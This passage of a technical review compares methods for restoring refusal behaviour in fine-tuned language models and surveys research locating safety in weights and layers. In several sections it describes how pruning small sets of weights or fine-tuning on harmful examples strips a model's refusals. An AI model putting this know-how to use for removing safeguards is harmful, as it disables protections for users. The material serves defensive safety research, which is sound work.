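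The differences are small, and Ao and colleagues designed the winning measure. More than the selection may also have changed, because they describe the repair with the exact projection, while Safe LoRA uses the shortcut C. They didn't try random modules either. But if most of the safety comes back with either of two measures that rank modules differently, the choice of modules may not matter much.

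### Merging a module changes the inputs of the next

SafeMERGE scores and merges each module independently. But each layer in a transformer takes the output of earlier layers as its input, so a merge in layer 5 changes the inputs to layers 6 to 32, whose weights were trained with different inputs from the earlier layers.

A toy example shows why this matters for selection. Suppose a network has two layers, each of which multiplies its input by a number. The numbers are 2 and 1 in the fine-tuned model and 1 and 2 in the safe model, so both models turn an input of 1 into an output of 2. Merging with α = 0.8 gives 1.8 in the first layer and 1.2 in the second. With both layers merged, the output is 1.8 × 1.2 = 2.16. With only the second merged, the output is 2 × 1.2 = 2.4, which is further from the original 2 because the safe model's second layer was suited to the smaller input it received from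 its own first layer.

*Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* (Buzzega, Salami and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of mismatch in image models by calculating the distance between the distributions of each layer's inputs before and after merging the layers below it. The mismatch appeared in every layer and grew sharply with depth. It was worse in the larger of two models, and worse for the query, key and value projections than for the output projection. SafeMERGE usually changes query and value projections.

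Chain of Merges merges the network's layers in order. It merges the first layer, passes some example inputs through it, and uses the resulting activations to calculate the best merge for the second. It repeats this through the network, so each layer adapts to the inputs it will receive in the merged model. In a test that merged LoRA fine-tunes for eight image tasks, this raised the merged model's accuracy from 74.3% to 85.8% of what the separate models achieved. For six language tasks on Llama-3-8B, it rose from 97.5% to 99.8%.

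The gain in the language model is only about two points, and the mismatch probably harms SafeMERGE less than it harms these merges, because SafeMERGE combines two models instead of six or eight and keeps most of the task update. The correction also calculates merged weights from activations, while SafeMERGE takes a simple average. Buzzega and colleagues didn't measure safety, so nobody knows how much the mismatch affects refusals.

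Ranking modules is complicated because the safe model learned its 64 updates together, while SafeMERGE transfers fewer than half of them, and at reduced strength. An update in a late layer may do little without the early-layer update that changed its input, so the best group of eight modules needn't consist of the eight that help most individually. A score computed separately for each module can't detect this dependence.

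### Gaps in the tests

Djuhera and colleagues tuned SafeMERGE on the same benchmarks they report, so their results probably make it look slightly better than it is. Tuning can't explain a fall from 28.3% to 8.8%, but it could explain a lead of a point or two over the rival methods, which had fewer settings to adjust.

A more serious gap is that the original experiments don't test whether the merged models refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. This matters because a model that refused every request would score 0% on both safety benchmarks, and SafeMERGE adds weights from a model trained only on safe answers to harmful prompts. Scores on IFEval, which checks whether replies follow instructions such as a word limit, stayed within half a point of the fine-tuned models. The merged models therefore don't refuse everything, but they may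 still refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Djuhera and colleagues also conclude from IFEval and MMLU that the defences preserve general abilities. The MMLU scores can't support this for Llama-2, which scored 23.6% before fine-tuning and between 22.9% and 23.5% afterwards. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and a model already at chance can't show a loss of ability. A score this low also suggests a problem with the test set-up. The conclusion is better supported for the other three models, which scored between 61% and 69%.

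Djuhera and colleagues tested only direct harmful requests. They left out jailbreaks because they wanted to study safety loss from fine-tuning, not deliberate attacks. That is a reasonable limit for one paper, but people who want harmful answers will use jailbreaks, and a repair that restores refusals to direct requests might not work against them. Wang and colleagues also tested only single requests.

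The damage to repair also varies more than these experiments suggest. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning weakened safety inconsistently across datasets and training settings, so they mixed in unsafe examples. SafeMERGE's own tests all use models fine-tuned on harmless data, and it seems no one has published a test of it on a model fine-tuned with harmful examples.

Finally, the models are small and mostly old. Djuhera and colleagues tested four models with seven or eight billion weights, released between 2023 and 2024. The reruns add some smaller models, the newest being Gemma-3-4B, which was used to test Safe LoRA but not SafeMERGE. Wang and colleagues tested their own method on five models, including Qwen3-1.7B and GLM-4-9B, but compared it with SafeMERGE and Safe LoRA only on Qwen-2.5. No published test of either method seems to go beyond eight billion weights,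 so it is unclear whether eight modules, or 28, would make as much difference in a model ten or a hundred times larger.

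## What other ways are there to choose what to repair?

Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE score whole modules by cosine similarity and repair those that fall below a threshold. At least five other methods also aim to repair only selected parts of a model, but they differ in what unit they select, how they select it, or what they do to it. Their experiments also provide evidence on questions that remain open for Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE, such as whether projecting an update is better than deleting it.

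### Deleting the flagged updates

Safe Pruning LoRA (Ao et al., TACL, November 2025) uses E-DIEM to find the ten updates furthest from their projections. It then deletes them, which returns those modules to their aligned weights.

Ao and colleagues put LoRA on all four attention projections, which gives Llama-2 128 candidate modules. Ten modules are 8% of that total. The table compares deletion with their other version, which projects the flagged updates, on the same dialogue-summary fine-tunes as before. It shows the percentage of harmful prompts each model failed to refuse, then its ROUGE-1 summary score.

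| Model | Fine-tuned | Ten updates projected | Ten updates deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 25.3 / 31.0 | 6.7 / 31.1 | 6.9 / 30.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.5 / 30.9 | 6.2 / 30.5 | 5.7 / 31.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5 / 35.4 | 9.1 / 36.9 | 8.9 / 37.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 70.5 / 32.6 | 29.7 / 33.3 | 25.6 / 34.3 |

Deletion did slightly better than projection on both measures in three of the four models. These scores don't show that the projected updates kept anything useful for the task. The test is fairly weak, though, because more than 100 other modules in Llama-2 kept their full updates and could have been enough for the task on their own.

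If the projection shrinks updates to almost nothing, the method effectively deletes the ten largest ones. Deleting them without the projection would be a useful baseline and wouldn't require a base model.

Llama-2 regained most of its safety after very few deletions. The failure rate was 7.9% with five modules deleted, 6.9% with ten, 7.6% with fifteen and 8.6% with twenty. Deleting all 128 would restore the aligned model, which had a failure rate of 5.2%. The rise after ten could be noise, or the updates may partly offset one another.

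Marchenko Breneur and colleagues independently tested the method on their own fine-tunes. After ten deletions, failures to refuse fell only from 60.6% to 52.3% on Llama-3.2-3B and rose from 48.9% to 50.2% on Gemma-3-4B. Their training sets were about 18 times as large as the original experiment's, and the heavier training may have spread the damage over more than ten modules.

The baseline results in *ENCHTABLE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) are more evidence that Safe LoRA itself comes close to deletion. The paper compares Safe LoRA with two general-purpose merging methods, Model Breadcrumbs and Model Stock. On a LoRA fine-tune of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for code, the share of unsafe replies fell from 27.3% to 2.7% with Safe LoRA, 2.7% with Breadcrumbs and 2.8% with Model Stock. The original Instruct model's rate was 3.0%.

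The three methods also agreed closely on MAmmoTH2-8B-Plus, a published maths model built on Llama-3-8B, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.8% to between 3.4% and 3.7%, and unsafe replies rose from 47.1% to between 57.6% and 59.9%. Three different formulas would be unlikely to agree this closely unless all of them had nearly erased the fine-tune. In the first case, that would leave the safe Instruct model, but in the second it probably left the base model, which had not been trained to refuse.

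### Restoring individual weights

A whole module may be too coarse a unit if it contains both damaged weights and weights the task needs. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, restore individual entries of the LoRA matrices, which they call neurons:

1. Train two safe LoRA adapters on a base model, a weaker one (W₀) by imitating safe answers and a stronger one (W_a) by preference training such as DPO. Then extrapolate beyond the stronger one to get a reference, W_e = W_a + β(W_a − W₀), with β = 0.9.
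2. Run safety examples through the reference model and find each module's main output directions. Project the module's weights onto them and mark the largest 20% of the resulting entries as safety-critical.
3. Compute the cosine between the marked parts of the reference and the marked parts of the fine-tuned model, module by module.
4. Rank the modules by this cosine and skip each one with probability P_L + δr/N, where r is its rank, N is the number of modules, δ sets how much rank matters and P_L is 0.5. The modules that changed most have the best chance of repair.
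5. In the remaining modules, replace the marked entries with those of the reference.

Unlike the score in Safe LoRA, this cosine compares the fine-tuned weights directly with safe ones, so it can distinguish an update that reinforces safety from one that reverses it. But it works only if the alignment is in a LoRA adapter that the later fine-tuning continues to train, which appears to be how Yi and colleagues set up their experiments. In Meta's chat models, the alignment is in the frozen weights, so there is no safe adapter to compare against.

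Yi and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples from SST-2, a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative, with 5% harmful examples mixed in. NLSR lowered the share of harmful replies from 56.6% to 20.4%, while Safe LoRA lowered it only to 52.1%. NLSR also raised accuracy from 94.8% to 95.2%.

Yi and colleagues also tried restoring randomly chosen weights, a control that is missing for SafeMERGE. This left 46.1% of replies harmful, less than a third of NLSR's improvement. Choosing weights by each of three standard measures of their importance for safe answers left between 30.1% and 31.4% harmful. The choice of weights therefore matters in NLSR, although they don't report how many random selections they tried.

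NLSR's lead of about ten points over the importance measures is less secure. In the main results, the harmful share after repair was 19.7% for a news classification task and 15.4% for maths. In a later comparison with the same stated settings, it was 29.9% and 25.1%. The random draw in step 4 could explain the difference, since two runs can repair different modules. In the later comparison, the harmful share was 44.4% and 41.5% when the stronger adapter was used without the extrapolation, so about 15 points of the improvement came from a safer source of weights. SafeMERGE's lead over other merges may also come partly from a safer source.

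### Adding different amounts of safety

EnchTable and LSSF leave the task update unchanged and add a safety update. Both derive the safety update from a harmfully trained copy of an aligned model, as RESTA does, but vary how much of it they add to each module.

Wu and colleagues set the amount according to how much the safety update interferes with the task. For module i, EnchTable computes

W_i ← W_i + α e^(−sᵢ) Δᵢ, where sᵢ = ‖(UᵀU − I) Σ (VᵀV − I)‖₁

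Δᵢ is the safety update. The columns of U are the main output directions of the safety and task updates, the columns of V are their main input directions, and Σ contains the singular values. If the two updates share no directions, UᵀU and VᵀV equal the identity I, so sᵢ is zero and the module gets the full amount. The factor α makes the safety update a tenth as large as the task update overall.

This score protects the task but doesn't measure damage to safety. If fine-tuning harms safety by changing the same directions that safety training uses, EnchTable adds the least safety where it is most needed. The score also isn't normalised, so it grows with the size of the two updates. An implementer needs to check which norm ‖·‖₁ means. By a rough estimate, adding up all the entries would make the score so large that e^(−sᵢ) would be practically zero, so Wu and colleagues probably mean the largest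 column sum.

EnchTable still cut unsafe replies from 80.2% to 4.6% on a published Llama-3-8B code model, while the average coding score fell from 67.4% to 64.7%. On the maths model that Safe LoRA ruined, EnchTable cut unsafe replies from 47.1% to 1.8%, and the maths score stayed at about 60%.

An ablation on the code model shows that the repair depends on both the scaling and how Wu and colleagues train the harmful copy. For that training, they replace the network with its linear approximation around the starting weights, which is meant to keep the safety update from disturbing other skills. With ordinary training instead, the repaired model gave 63.7% unsafe replies, compared with 2.9% for the corresponding full method. Without the scaling, the repair had no effect (80.6% unsafe replies). But that test removed α and e^(−sᵢ) together, so it doesn't show whether varying the scaling between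 modules helps.

LSSF filters the safety update inside each module. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, run 128 harmful prompts with refusals through the aligned model and record each module's outputs. After standardising the outputs, they find the main directions uᵢ and their singular values σᵢ, then keep the smallest number of directions r for which

H_r / H_n > η, where H_r = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ over the first r directions and pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ²

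H is an entropy, and H_n is its value for all n directions. Modules whose outputs vary along only a few directions keep fewer of them. The repair is

W ← W + α Σ aᵢ² uᵢuᵢᵀ δ

where δ is the module's safety update and aᵢ falls from a chosen maximum for the strongest direction to 1 for the last one kept. With a maximum of 1.5, LSSF adds the strongest direction at 2.25 times its original strength, before the overall factor α.

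Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA to sort Yahoo Answers questions by topic, apparently with harmful examples in the training data. The fine-tuned model refused 4% of AdvBench prompts. LSSF raised this to 100%, while classification accuracy went from 63% to 64%. RESTA raised refusals to only 33% and cut accuracy to 25%, but Zhou and colleagues ran it at twice the strength that Bhardwaj and colleagues had used.

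A second experiment is better evidence for the filter. Training the same Instruct model to resist jailbreaks made it safer but reduced its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 68.3% to 20.0%. Adding only the part of that update that the filter kept to the original model made it just as safe, with a BBH score of 68.5%, so the filter evidently removed whatever had damaged the model's reasoning.

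The remaining directions are less clearly specific to safety. Zhou and colleagues recorded outputs only for harmful prompts, so the module may use the main directions for any text. They also didn't try random directions, which matched V's own directions in several of Ponkshe and colleagues' tests.

### Shrinking the update gradually

CSULoRA, the method of Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, adds nothing and shrinks parts of the task update instead. It uses the strongest input and output directions of V, which cover 95% of its energy on each side, to split each update into four blocks: inside both sets of directions, inside only the input set, inside only the output set, and outside both. The first block stays unchanged. CSULoRA multiplies each of the others by

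γ = 1 / (1 + E/E_ref), where E_ref = E_inside + 0.05 E_total

E is the given block's energy, and E_inside is the first block's energy. Since E can't exceed E_total, E/E_ref is at most 20, so every block keeps at least 1/21 of its size, or about 5%. The last step compresses the result to the adapter's original rank.

The formula shrinks larger blocks more, regardless of how far they are from the aligned directions. Suppose the 95% rule keeps 60% of the directions on each side, about what a random square V would need, and the update is spread evenly. The two mixed blocks each hold 24% of the energy and keep 63% of their size. The block outside both sets holds 16% of the energy and keeps 72% of its size, so the least aligned part shrinks the least. If the rule keeps only 20% of the directions, the order reverses, and the mixed blocks keep 36% while the outside block keeps 12%.

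CSULoRA worked well on both models that Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested. On Llama-3.2-3B, failures to refuse fell from 60.6% to 1.7%, and the instruction-following score fell from 83.0% to 79.2%, still above the original model's 73.6%. On Gemma-3-4B, failures to refuse fell from 48.9% to 1.4%, and the instruction-following score rose from 84.4% to 85.8%. The repaired models also refused more often than the originals, but the difference was only five or six replies on 520 prompts.

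The CSULoRA paper doesn't compare its method with shrinking every update equally. Lee and colleagues found that projection usually beats uniform shrinkage, so the projection directions probably help CSULoRA, but nobody has measured how much.

### What the signals observe

The table sets out the five methods side by side.

| Method | Unit | Signal | Repair | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Pruning LoRA | Module | Distance from the update to its projection | Delete the update in ten modules | None |
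| NLSR | Entry of a LoRA matrix, in selected modules | Importance for safe answers, then cosine with a safe reference | Copy entries from the reference | Safe answers, preference pairs and safety examples |
| EnchTable | Module | Overlap between safety and task updates | Add more or less of the safety update | 1,000 harmful question–answer pairs |
| LSSF | Output direction within a module | Outputs on harmful prompts | Add the filtered safety update | 500 harmful pairs, plus 128 harmful prompts with refusals |
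| CSULoRA | Block of an update | Energy inside and outside V's main directions | Shrink three of four blocks | None |

Safe Pruning LoRA and CSULoRA compute their signals from weights alone, as Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE do. EnchTable's score also uses only weights, although one of the two updates it compares was produced using harmful examples. These signals can show that fine-tuning changed a module in an unusual way, but not whether the change affected any of the model's replies.

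NLSR and LSSF use activations on safety-related prompts, which brings them closer to observing safety. But they run those prompts only through the reference or aligned model, not the fine-tuned one, so they can find weights or directions that are active when a safe model refuses, but not the ones that fine-tuning damaged. NLSR partly makes up for this by comparing weights afterwards. LSSF computes its correction without using the fine-tuned model, so every fine-tune of the same aligned model gets the same correction.

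None of the five methods chooses what to repair by checking how the fine-tuned model answers harmful prompts. That would require many test runs and a judge, which the methods are designed to avoid.

### Thresholds and graded repairs

A hard threshold leaves most of the fine-tuned model unchanged, lets the user list the modules that changed, and has an obvious control, which is to repair a random selection of the same size. Its disadvantage is that it treats modules just below and just above τ very differently. With a threshold of 0.70, SafeMERGE applies the full-strength repair to a module that scores 0.699 and leaves one that scores 0.701 alone, although nothing suggests a real difference between them.

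Thresholds also transfer poorly between models. Using a threshold of 0.2 on their own cosine measure, Yi and colleagues flagged fewer than a fifth as many modules in a model aligned with one preference-training method (ORPO) as in a model aligned with another (KTO). Repairing a fixed number of the worst modules, say ten, avoids this problem, but it changes ten modules even if fine-tuning did no harm, and leaves forty unrepaired if it damaged fifty.

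Graded methods have no sharp cutoff, but they alter every module they cover, so an error in the signal affects the whole fine-tune. They are also harder to test because there are no selected modules to swap for random ones. A fair control would have to shuffle the repair amounts between modules, and none of the papers on graded methods reports such a test.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, who designed CSULoRA, compared the methods directly on models fine-tuned with 5% unsafe data, and their results favour changing every module. CSULoRA and RESTA, which do this, brought failures to refuse below 7% on both models. Safe LoRA did so only on Gemma, and Safe Pruning LoRA on neither. RESTA also reduced instruction following by 16 to 21 points, a loss that CSULoRA largely avoided. After harmless fine-tuning, which usually does less damage, a selective repair might be enough.

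Neither the comparison nor the experiments on the other four methods include SafeMERGE, so it is unknown whether any of these methods would beat it on the same fine-tunes.

### Which parts the methods select

Ao and colleagues plotted the ten modules that each of two measures selected in a 32-layer model. Safe LoRA's cosine measure mainly selected modules in the first and last layers, while their distance measure selected modules throughout the network. Repairing either set restored most of the refusals, so the two measures don't identify a single group of damaged layers.

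LSSF repairs every module, but the number of directions it keeps varies. In Llama-3.1-8B, q_proj needs the smallest share of its directions in the early layers, and o_proj needs the smallest share in the late ones. Zhou and colleagues interpret a small share as a high density of safety information. In layer 15, the shares for q_proj and v_proj differ by more than 30 percentage points. Part of that gap may come from the shapes of the modules. v_proj has a quarter as many outputs as q_proj, so the same number of directions makes up a larger share.

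The CSULoRA and EnchTable papers give no layer-by-layer results. However, to save memory, one version of EnchTable changes only the MLP modules in the middle eight layers, skipping the first 12 and last 12. On code, 1.9% of its replies were unsafe, compared with 4.6% for the version that also changes attention, and its coding score was nearly the same. Wu and colleagues didn't try eight layers elsewhere in the network, so the middle may be a good place for the repair, or any eight layers may be enough.

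NLSR selected MLP modules most often in the first layers of Llama-3-8B and attention modules most often in the last few. It never selected some modules in the middle, such as q_proj and o_proj in layer 16. In Mistral-7B, it followed a similar pattern at both ends and selected even fewer modules in between. Yet when Yi and colleagues restored one group of layers at a time, restoring layers 8 to 11 reduced harmful replies the most, though accuracy on news classification fell substantially.

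## Where do independent methods locate safety, and do they agree?

The repair methods disagree about where a fine-tuned model needs repair. Research on safety localization can serve as an independent check because its goal was to explain refusals, not to choose modules for a merge.

Some researchers remove weights and check whether the model stops refusing. Others freeze weights during fine-tuning and check whether the model still refuses afterward, or copy weights into another model and check whether that model then refuses. Still others study activations without changing the weights. These experiments can locate safety in different parts of the same model without any of them being wrong.

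### Removing weights

In an influential early study, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues searched for where safety is located in a model. They borrowed two scoring rules from pruning, which means deleting weights to make a network smaller. SNIP multiplies each weight by the gradient of the loss to estimate how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. Wanda multiplies the size of a weight by the typical size of its input to estimate how much the module's output would change.

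Wei and colleagues scored every weight on harmful prompts paired with refusals and again on ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that ranked high only for refusals. Setting those weights to zero made the models comply with harmful requests but left most of their general ability intact. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) summarise the critical region as about 3% of the weights, or about 2.5% of the ranks when Wei and colleagues removed directions instead of single weights. Safety and general ability were easier to tell apart in MLP modules than in attention modules.

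The 3% figure gives little information about which layers matter, because both rules select the top-scoring weights within each module (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026, *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*). Every module therefore contributes the same share until the weights needed for ordinary instructions are removed.

Researchers who removed larger pieces found safety in other places. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues pruned whole layers and found that several critical ones were early in the network. SafeNeuron measures how much the model's internal representation of a harmful query changes when each neuron (here, a single row or column of a weight matrix) is removed, then selects the neurons that matter for every query in a set. These make up less than 1% of the weights and lie in the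 first several layers. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2025) points to attention instead. According to Li and colleagues, disabling a single attention head in its experiment made harmful replies 16 times as common.

Removing part of a model can show that refusal depends on that part, but not that the part contains the safety training. For example, an early layer may be critical only because every later layer depends on its output.

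### Comparing hidden states

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) examines where a chat model starts to treat harmful prompts differently from normal ones. The researchers gave each model 100 normal and 100 harmful questions and recorded the hidden state, the vector that one layer passes to the next, at the last token of each question. At every layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the hidden states for random pairs of normal questions, and for random pairs of one normal and one harmful question.

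If a layer handles both kinds of question alike, the two averages are about equal. In all four models tested, the averages matched in the first few layers, moved apart in the middle and then levelled off. According to Baek's slides on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, the pretrained versions of three of the models lacked this pattern. The fourth, Phi-3, has no public pretrained version to compare. So the gap seems to come from alignment training, although instruction tuning may account for part of it, as with the alignment difference V.

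To find the exact boundaries, the researchers used over-refusal, the refusal of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous:

1. Take a candidate range of layers from the middle zone and multiply all of its weights by a constant.
2. Run the model on 731 harmless prompts of this kind and count the refusals.
3. Extend the range by one layer and repeat.

With a constant above 1, adding a safety-related layer to the range should increase the number of refusals, while adding an unrelated layer should dilute the effect and reduce it. The range therefore ends where refusals peak. For Phi-3, the constant was 0.8, so the range ends where refusals are fewest.

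| Model | Layers in the model | Safety layers | Share of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 6–12 | 22% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 32 | 6–14 | 28% |
| Gemma-2B-it | 18 | 6–11 | 33% |
| Phi-3-mini | 32 | 11–15 | 16% |

"Middle" is a loose description, since in the three 32-layer models the whole range comes before the halfway point.

### Freezing the safety layers

*Safety Layers* then fine-tuned the models with these layers frozen, using normal data, harmful data and two kinds of disguised attack. Baek reports that harmful replies were much rarer than after full fine-tuning, while task performance was similar. But freezing any large part of a network might limit the damage, so the comparison with full fine-tuning doesn't by itself establish that these particular layers matter.

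Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, got a similar result with much less of the model. They froze the 7.5% of its components they had identified as critical to safety, and the model stayed safe during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues, however, found that fine-tuning attacks still worked when they froze the weights they had identified as safety-critical.

The share of weights frozen could explain the difference. Fine-tuning can work around a frozen weight by changing its inputs or by training other weights to override its effect. This is easier when 97% of the weights remain free than when several complete layers are fixed. The difference could also come from the attacks, since fine-tuning on a few harmful examples weakens refusals much more than fine-tuning on an ordinary task. No experiment seems to have varied both the frozen share and the attack, so there is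 little evidence for either explanation yet.

### Copying weights into an unaligned model

Weight transplantation reverses the logic of pruning. Instead of damaging a safe model, Zong and colleagues took a model that rarely refuses, replaced some of its weights with those of a safety-trained twin, and counted how many refusals came across. They used two pairs:

- RealSafe-R1-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which have 28 layers. RealSafe is the DeepSeek model after safety training on about 15,000 examples, 10,000 of them direct harmful queries and 5,000 jailbreaks.
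- saferlhf_ultra_sft and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 32 layers. The aligned model comes from the Instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, with further training on a safety dataset.

The RealSafe pair gives a cleaner comparison because its two models differ only in safety training. In the Llama pair, the unaligned model's name suggests that it is the pretrained model. If so, the transplanted weights also carry Meta's chat training, and a hybrid might fail to refuse just because only half of it comes from a chat model.

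Zong and colleagues kept only prompts that the aligned model refused and its twin answered. The counts therefore show what share of the difference between the twins a transplant carries over, not how often the hybrid would refuse in general use. The main experiments used up to 30 prompts per benchmark, and the researchers read every reply themselves. They then repeated the tests on the RealSafe pair with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

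| Weights copied from RealSafe | Refusals, 100 harmful prompts | Refusals, 100 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 8 | 0 |
| First half of the network | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the network | 44 | 7 |
| All attention modules | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP modules | 61 | 33 |

MLP weights also beat attention weights in all six of the smaller tests, by a factor of at least 2.7. Zong and colleagues conclude that refusals depend mainly on the MLP.

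Copying the MLP modules produced more refusals than copying the attention modules (61 versus eight) partly because the MLP modules in RealSafe's architecture contain about seven times as many weights. Zong and colleagues' next experiment allows a fairer comparison. They divided the MLP into blocks of four consecutive layers and copied one block at a time. Each block has almost exactly as many weights as all the attention modules combined.

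| Prompt set | All attention modules | Single MLP blocks, lowest to highest | MLP block of layers 8–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt (30 prompts) | 5 | 1–7 | 7 |
| SGXSTest (30) | 2 | 0–3 | 3 |
| AdvBench (30) | 10 | 4–10 | 10 |
| Larger set (100) | 8 | 4–13 | 13 |

At equal size, attention does about as well as a typical MLP block, and on AdvBench it ties with the best one. Most of the transferable refusals are in the MLP, but so are most of the weights, so these results don't show that an MLP weight is more likely than an attention weight to carry refusal.

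### How special are layers 8 to 11?

Zong and colleagues also searched for the best combination of blocks. Starting from the unaligned twin, they added whichever MLP block gave the most refusals, then the block that helped most alongside it, and so on. They ran this greedy search for both pairs on three benchmarks, and the block of layers 8–11 came first all six times. (They number layers from 0, so these are the ninth to twelfth.)

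The block ranked first in all six cases, but the margins were tiny. On SGXSTest, it tied with four others for RealSafe, and no block produced any refusals for the Llama pair, so a tie-break based on other safe answers settled both cases. In each of the other four cases, the block led by one refusal out of 30 prompts.

The same experiments happened to test one model three times, which shows how much random variation to expect. Transplanting all seven RealSafe blocks produces the same model regardless of the order. Yet when tested after three different orders, that model wrongly refused 3, 3 and 6 of 30 harmless OR-Bench prompts. Sampling replies at temperature 0.6 would explain the variation. A lead of one refusal is well within that range.

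The larger test only weakly supports layers 8–11, which gave 13 refusals out of 100, against 11 for layers 20–23 and 8 for layers 4–7. Still, the same block ranked first in two different architectures, and it overlaps with the ranges in *Safety Layers* for all four models, though for Phi-3 only at layer 11. But the evidence suggests that the block has only a slight advantage, and most of RealSafe's refusals need weights from outside it.

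Tests on larger sections also gave conflicting results on depth. In RealSafe, the second half of the network produced nearly twice as many refusals as the first, even though layers 8–11 are in the first half. In the Llama pair, the first half produced 18 refusals on TwinPrompt and 10 on AdvBench, while the second half produced none on either.

### Blocks that help only in company

In the larger RealSafe test, the greedy search produced 13, 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64 refusals with one to six blocks, then 61 with all seven, which make up the complete MLP. Zong and colleagues take this drop as evidence that adding aligned weights can reduce safety. Refusals also fell at some point in five of the six smaller searches.

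A difference of three prompts out of 100 could easily be chance, especially when the search uses the same prompts to pick the best result at each step. Other results show more clearly that the blocks interact. Layers 16–19 alone produced at most seven refusals, but adding them to layers 8–11 raised the count from 13 to 29. In the Llama pair, transplanting the eight blocks one at a time produced three TwinPrompt refusals in total, while transplanting all eight together produced 21. Adding layers 20–23 as the final block raised the TwinPrompt count from 12 to 21, but adding the same block to six others cut SGXSTest refusals from eight to four.

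Similar interactions appeared within RealSafe's best block. Layer 8 alone gave 3, 5 and 6 refusals on the three benchmarks. Adding layer 9 lowered the counts on all three, to 2, 3 and 2, though these numbers are small.

Transplanting the full MLP also makes the hybrid refuse 33 harmless prompts, compared with two for attention. Because of the filtering, the aligned model refuses all, or nearly all, of these 100 harmless prompts. The hybrid keeps about 61% of the wanted refusals and 33% of the unwanted ones, so it is somewhat more selective than the model its MLP came from. Over-refusals rose steadily from 1 to 33 as more blocks were transplanted, with 23 at six blocks. The blocks appear to have been added in a different order than for the harmful prompts, so the combination that refused 64 harmful prompts may not be the one that refused 23 harmless ones.

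Both pairs have seven or eight billion weights, and Zong and colleagues don't know whether the pattern holds at other sizes or for other kinds of alignment training. Their test with more prompts used the same filter, so it doesn't show how the hybrids behave on an ordinary mix of requests.

### Predicting the reply in eight languages

In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) find the clearest safety signals much later in the network. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT, using thousands of potentially harmful questions about technology in English and seven other languages. Judge models labelled each reply harmful or harmless.

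The researchers used a sparse autoencoder at every layer to extract features from the activations at the end of the prompt. They then measured how much information each feature's activity gives about whether the reply will be harmful (its mutual information with the label). For each model and language, they recorded the layer where the top five features for harmful replies were most informative, and did the same for harmless replies.

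Of the resulting 48 peaks, 45 fall in the last third of the network. The three exceptions are all in Llama: layer 19 for harmful replies in English, layer 18 for harmless replies in German, and layer 14 for harmless replies in Vietnamese. The early layers contain almost no signal in any of the models.

The late peaks are consistent with the middle ranges in *Safety Layers* because the two studies measure different things. The hidden-state comparison in *Safety Layers* separates harmful prompts from normal ones. Upadhyaya and Sikdar used only questions that might be harmful and looked for features that predict the model's reply. Activations in layers closer to the output should reveal more about that reply, even if earlier layers had already determined it.

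Their interventions also work outside the peak layers. In one experiment with harmful questions in Vietnamese, they intervened at layer 19, which they had picked at random. They switched off the features linked to harmless Vietnamese replies and replaced those linked to harmful ones with their Chinese counterparts. Harmful replies fell by 6.3 percentage points in Llama, 1.9 in Gemma and 4.0 in Qwen. Qwen also largely stopped answering in Vietnamese, so the change affected more than safety.

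The location also varies with the language of the prompt. In Llama, the peak for harmful replies is at layer 19 in English and at layer 31, the last layer, in Chinese. In Gemma, it ranges from layer 28 in Chinese to layer 40 in English. A map based only on English prompts may therefore be wrong for other languages. Upadhyaya and Sikdar followed only five features of each kind per layer, so they could have missed a signal spread over many features.

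### Do different prompts lead to the same weights?

If safety has a fixed place in a network, a method should find that place with any reasonable set of harmful prompts. Li and colleagues call this convergent identifiability. They also expect that changing a real safety region will affect safety but not other abilities, though earlier researchers had already tested those two properties to some extent.

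They tested four methods: Wei and colleagues' weight scores (SNIP and Wanda), SafeNeuron, NLSR and the method from *Safety Layers*. They ran each of the three methods that select weights or neurons on ten sets of harmful prompts, usually the original set and nine new samples from a public collection. They measured agreement between runs by intersection over union (IoU), the number of weights or neurons selected in all ten runs divided by the number selected in at least one. They then removed every weight or neuron that the same method identified as important for ordinary instructions, and measured agreement again.

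| Method | Unit | IoU over ten datasets | IoU without utility items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Weight | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Weight | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Entry of a LoRA matrix | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The ranges cover three or four models per method, and several thresholds for SNIP and Wanda. Li and colleagues conclude that the methods find patterns specific to each dataset rather than a stable safety region.

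IoU over ten sets is a harsh measure, though. A weight that nine of the ten runs select counts as a disagreement. If the ten regions are equally large and their IoU is J, then the share of each region that all ten have in common lies between

10J / (9 + J) and 10J / (1 + 9J)

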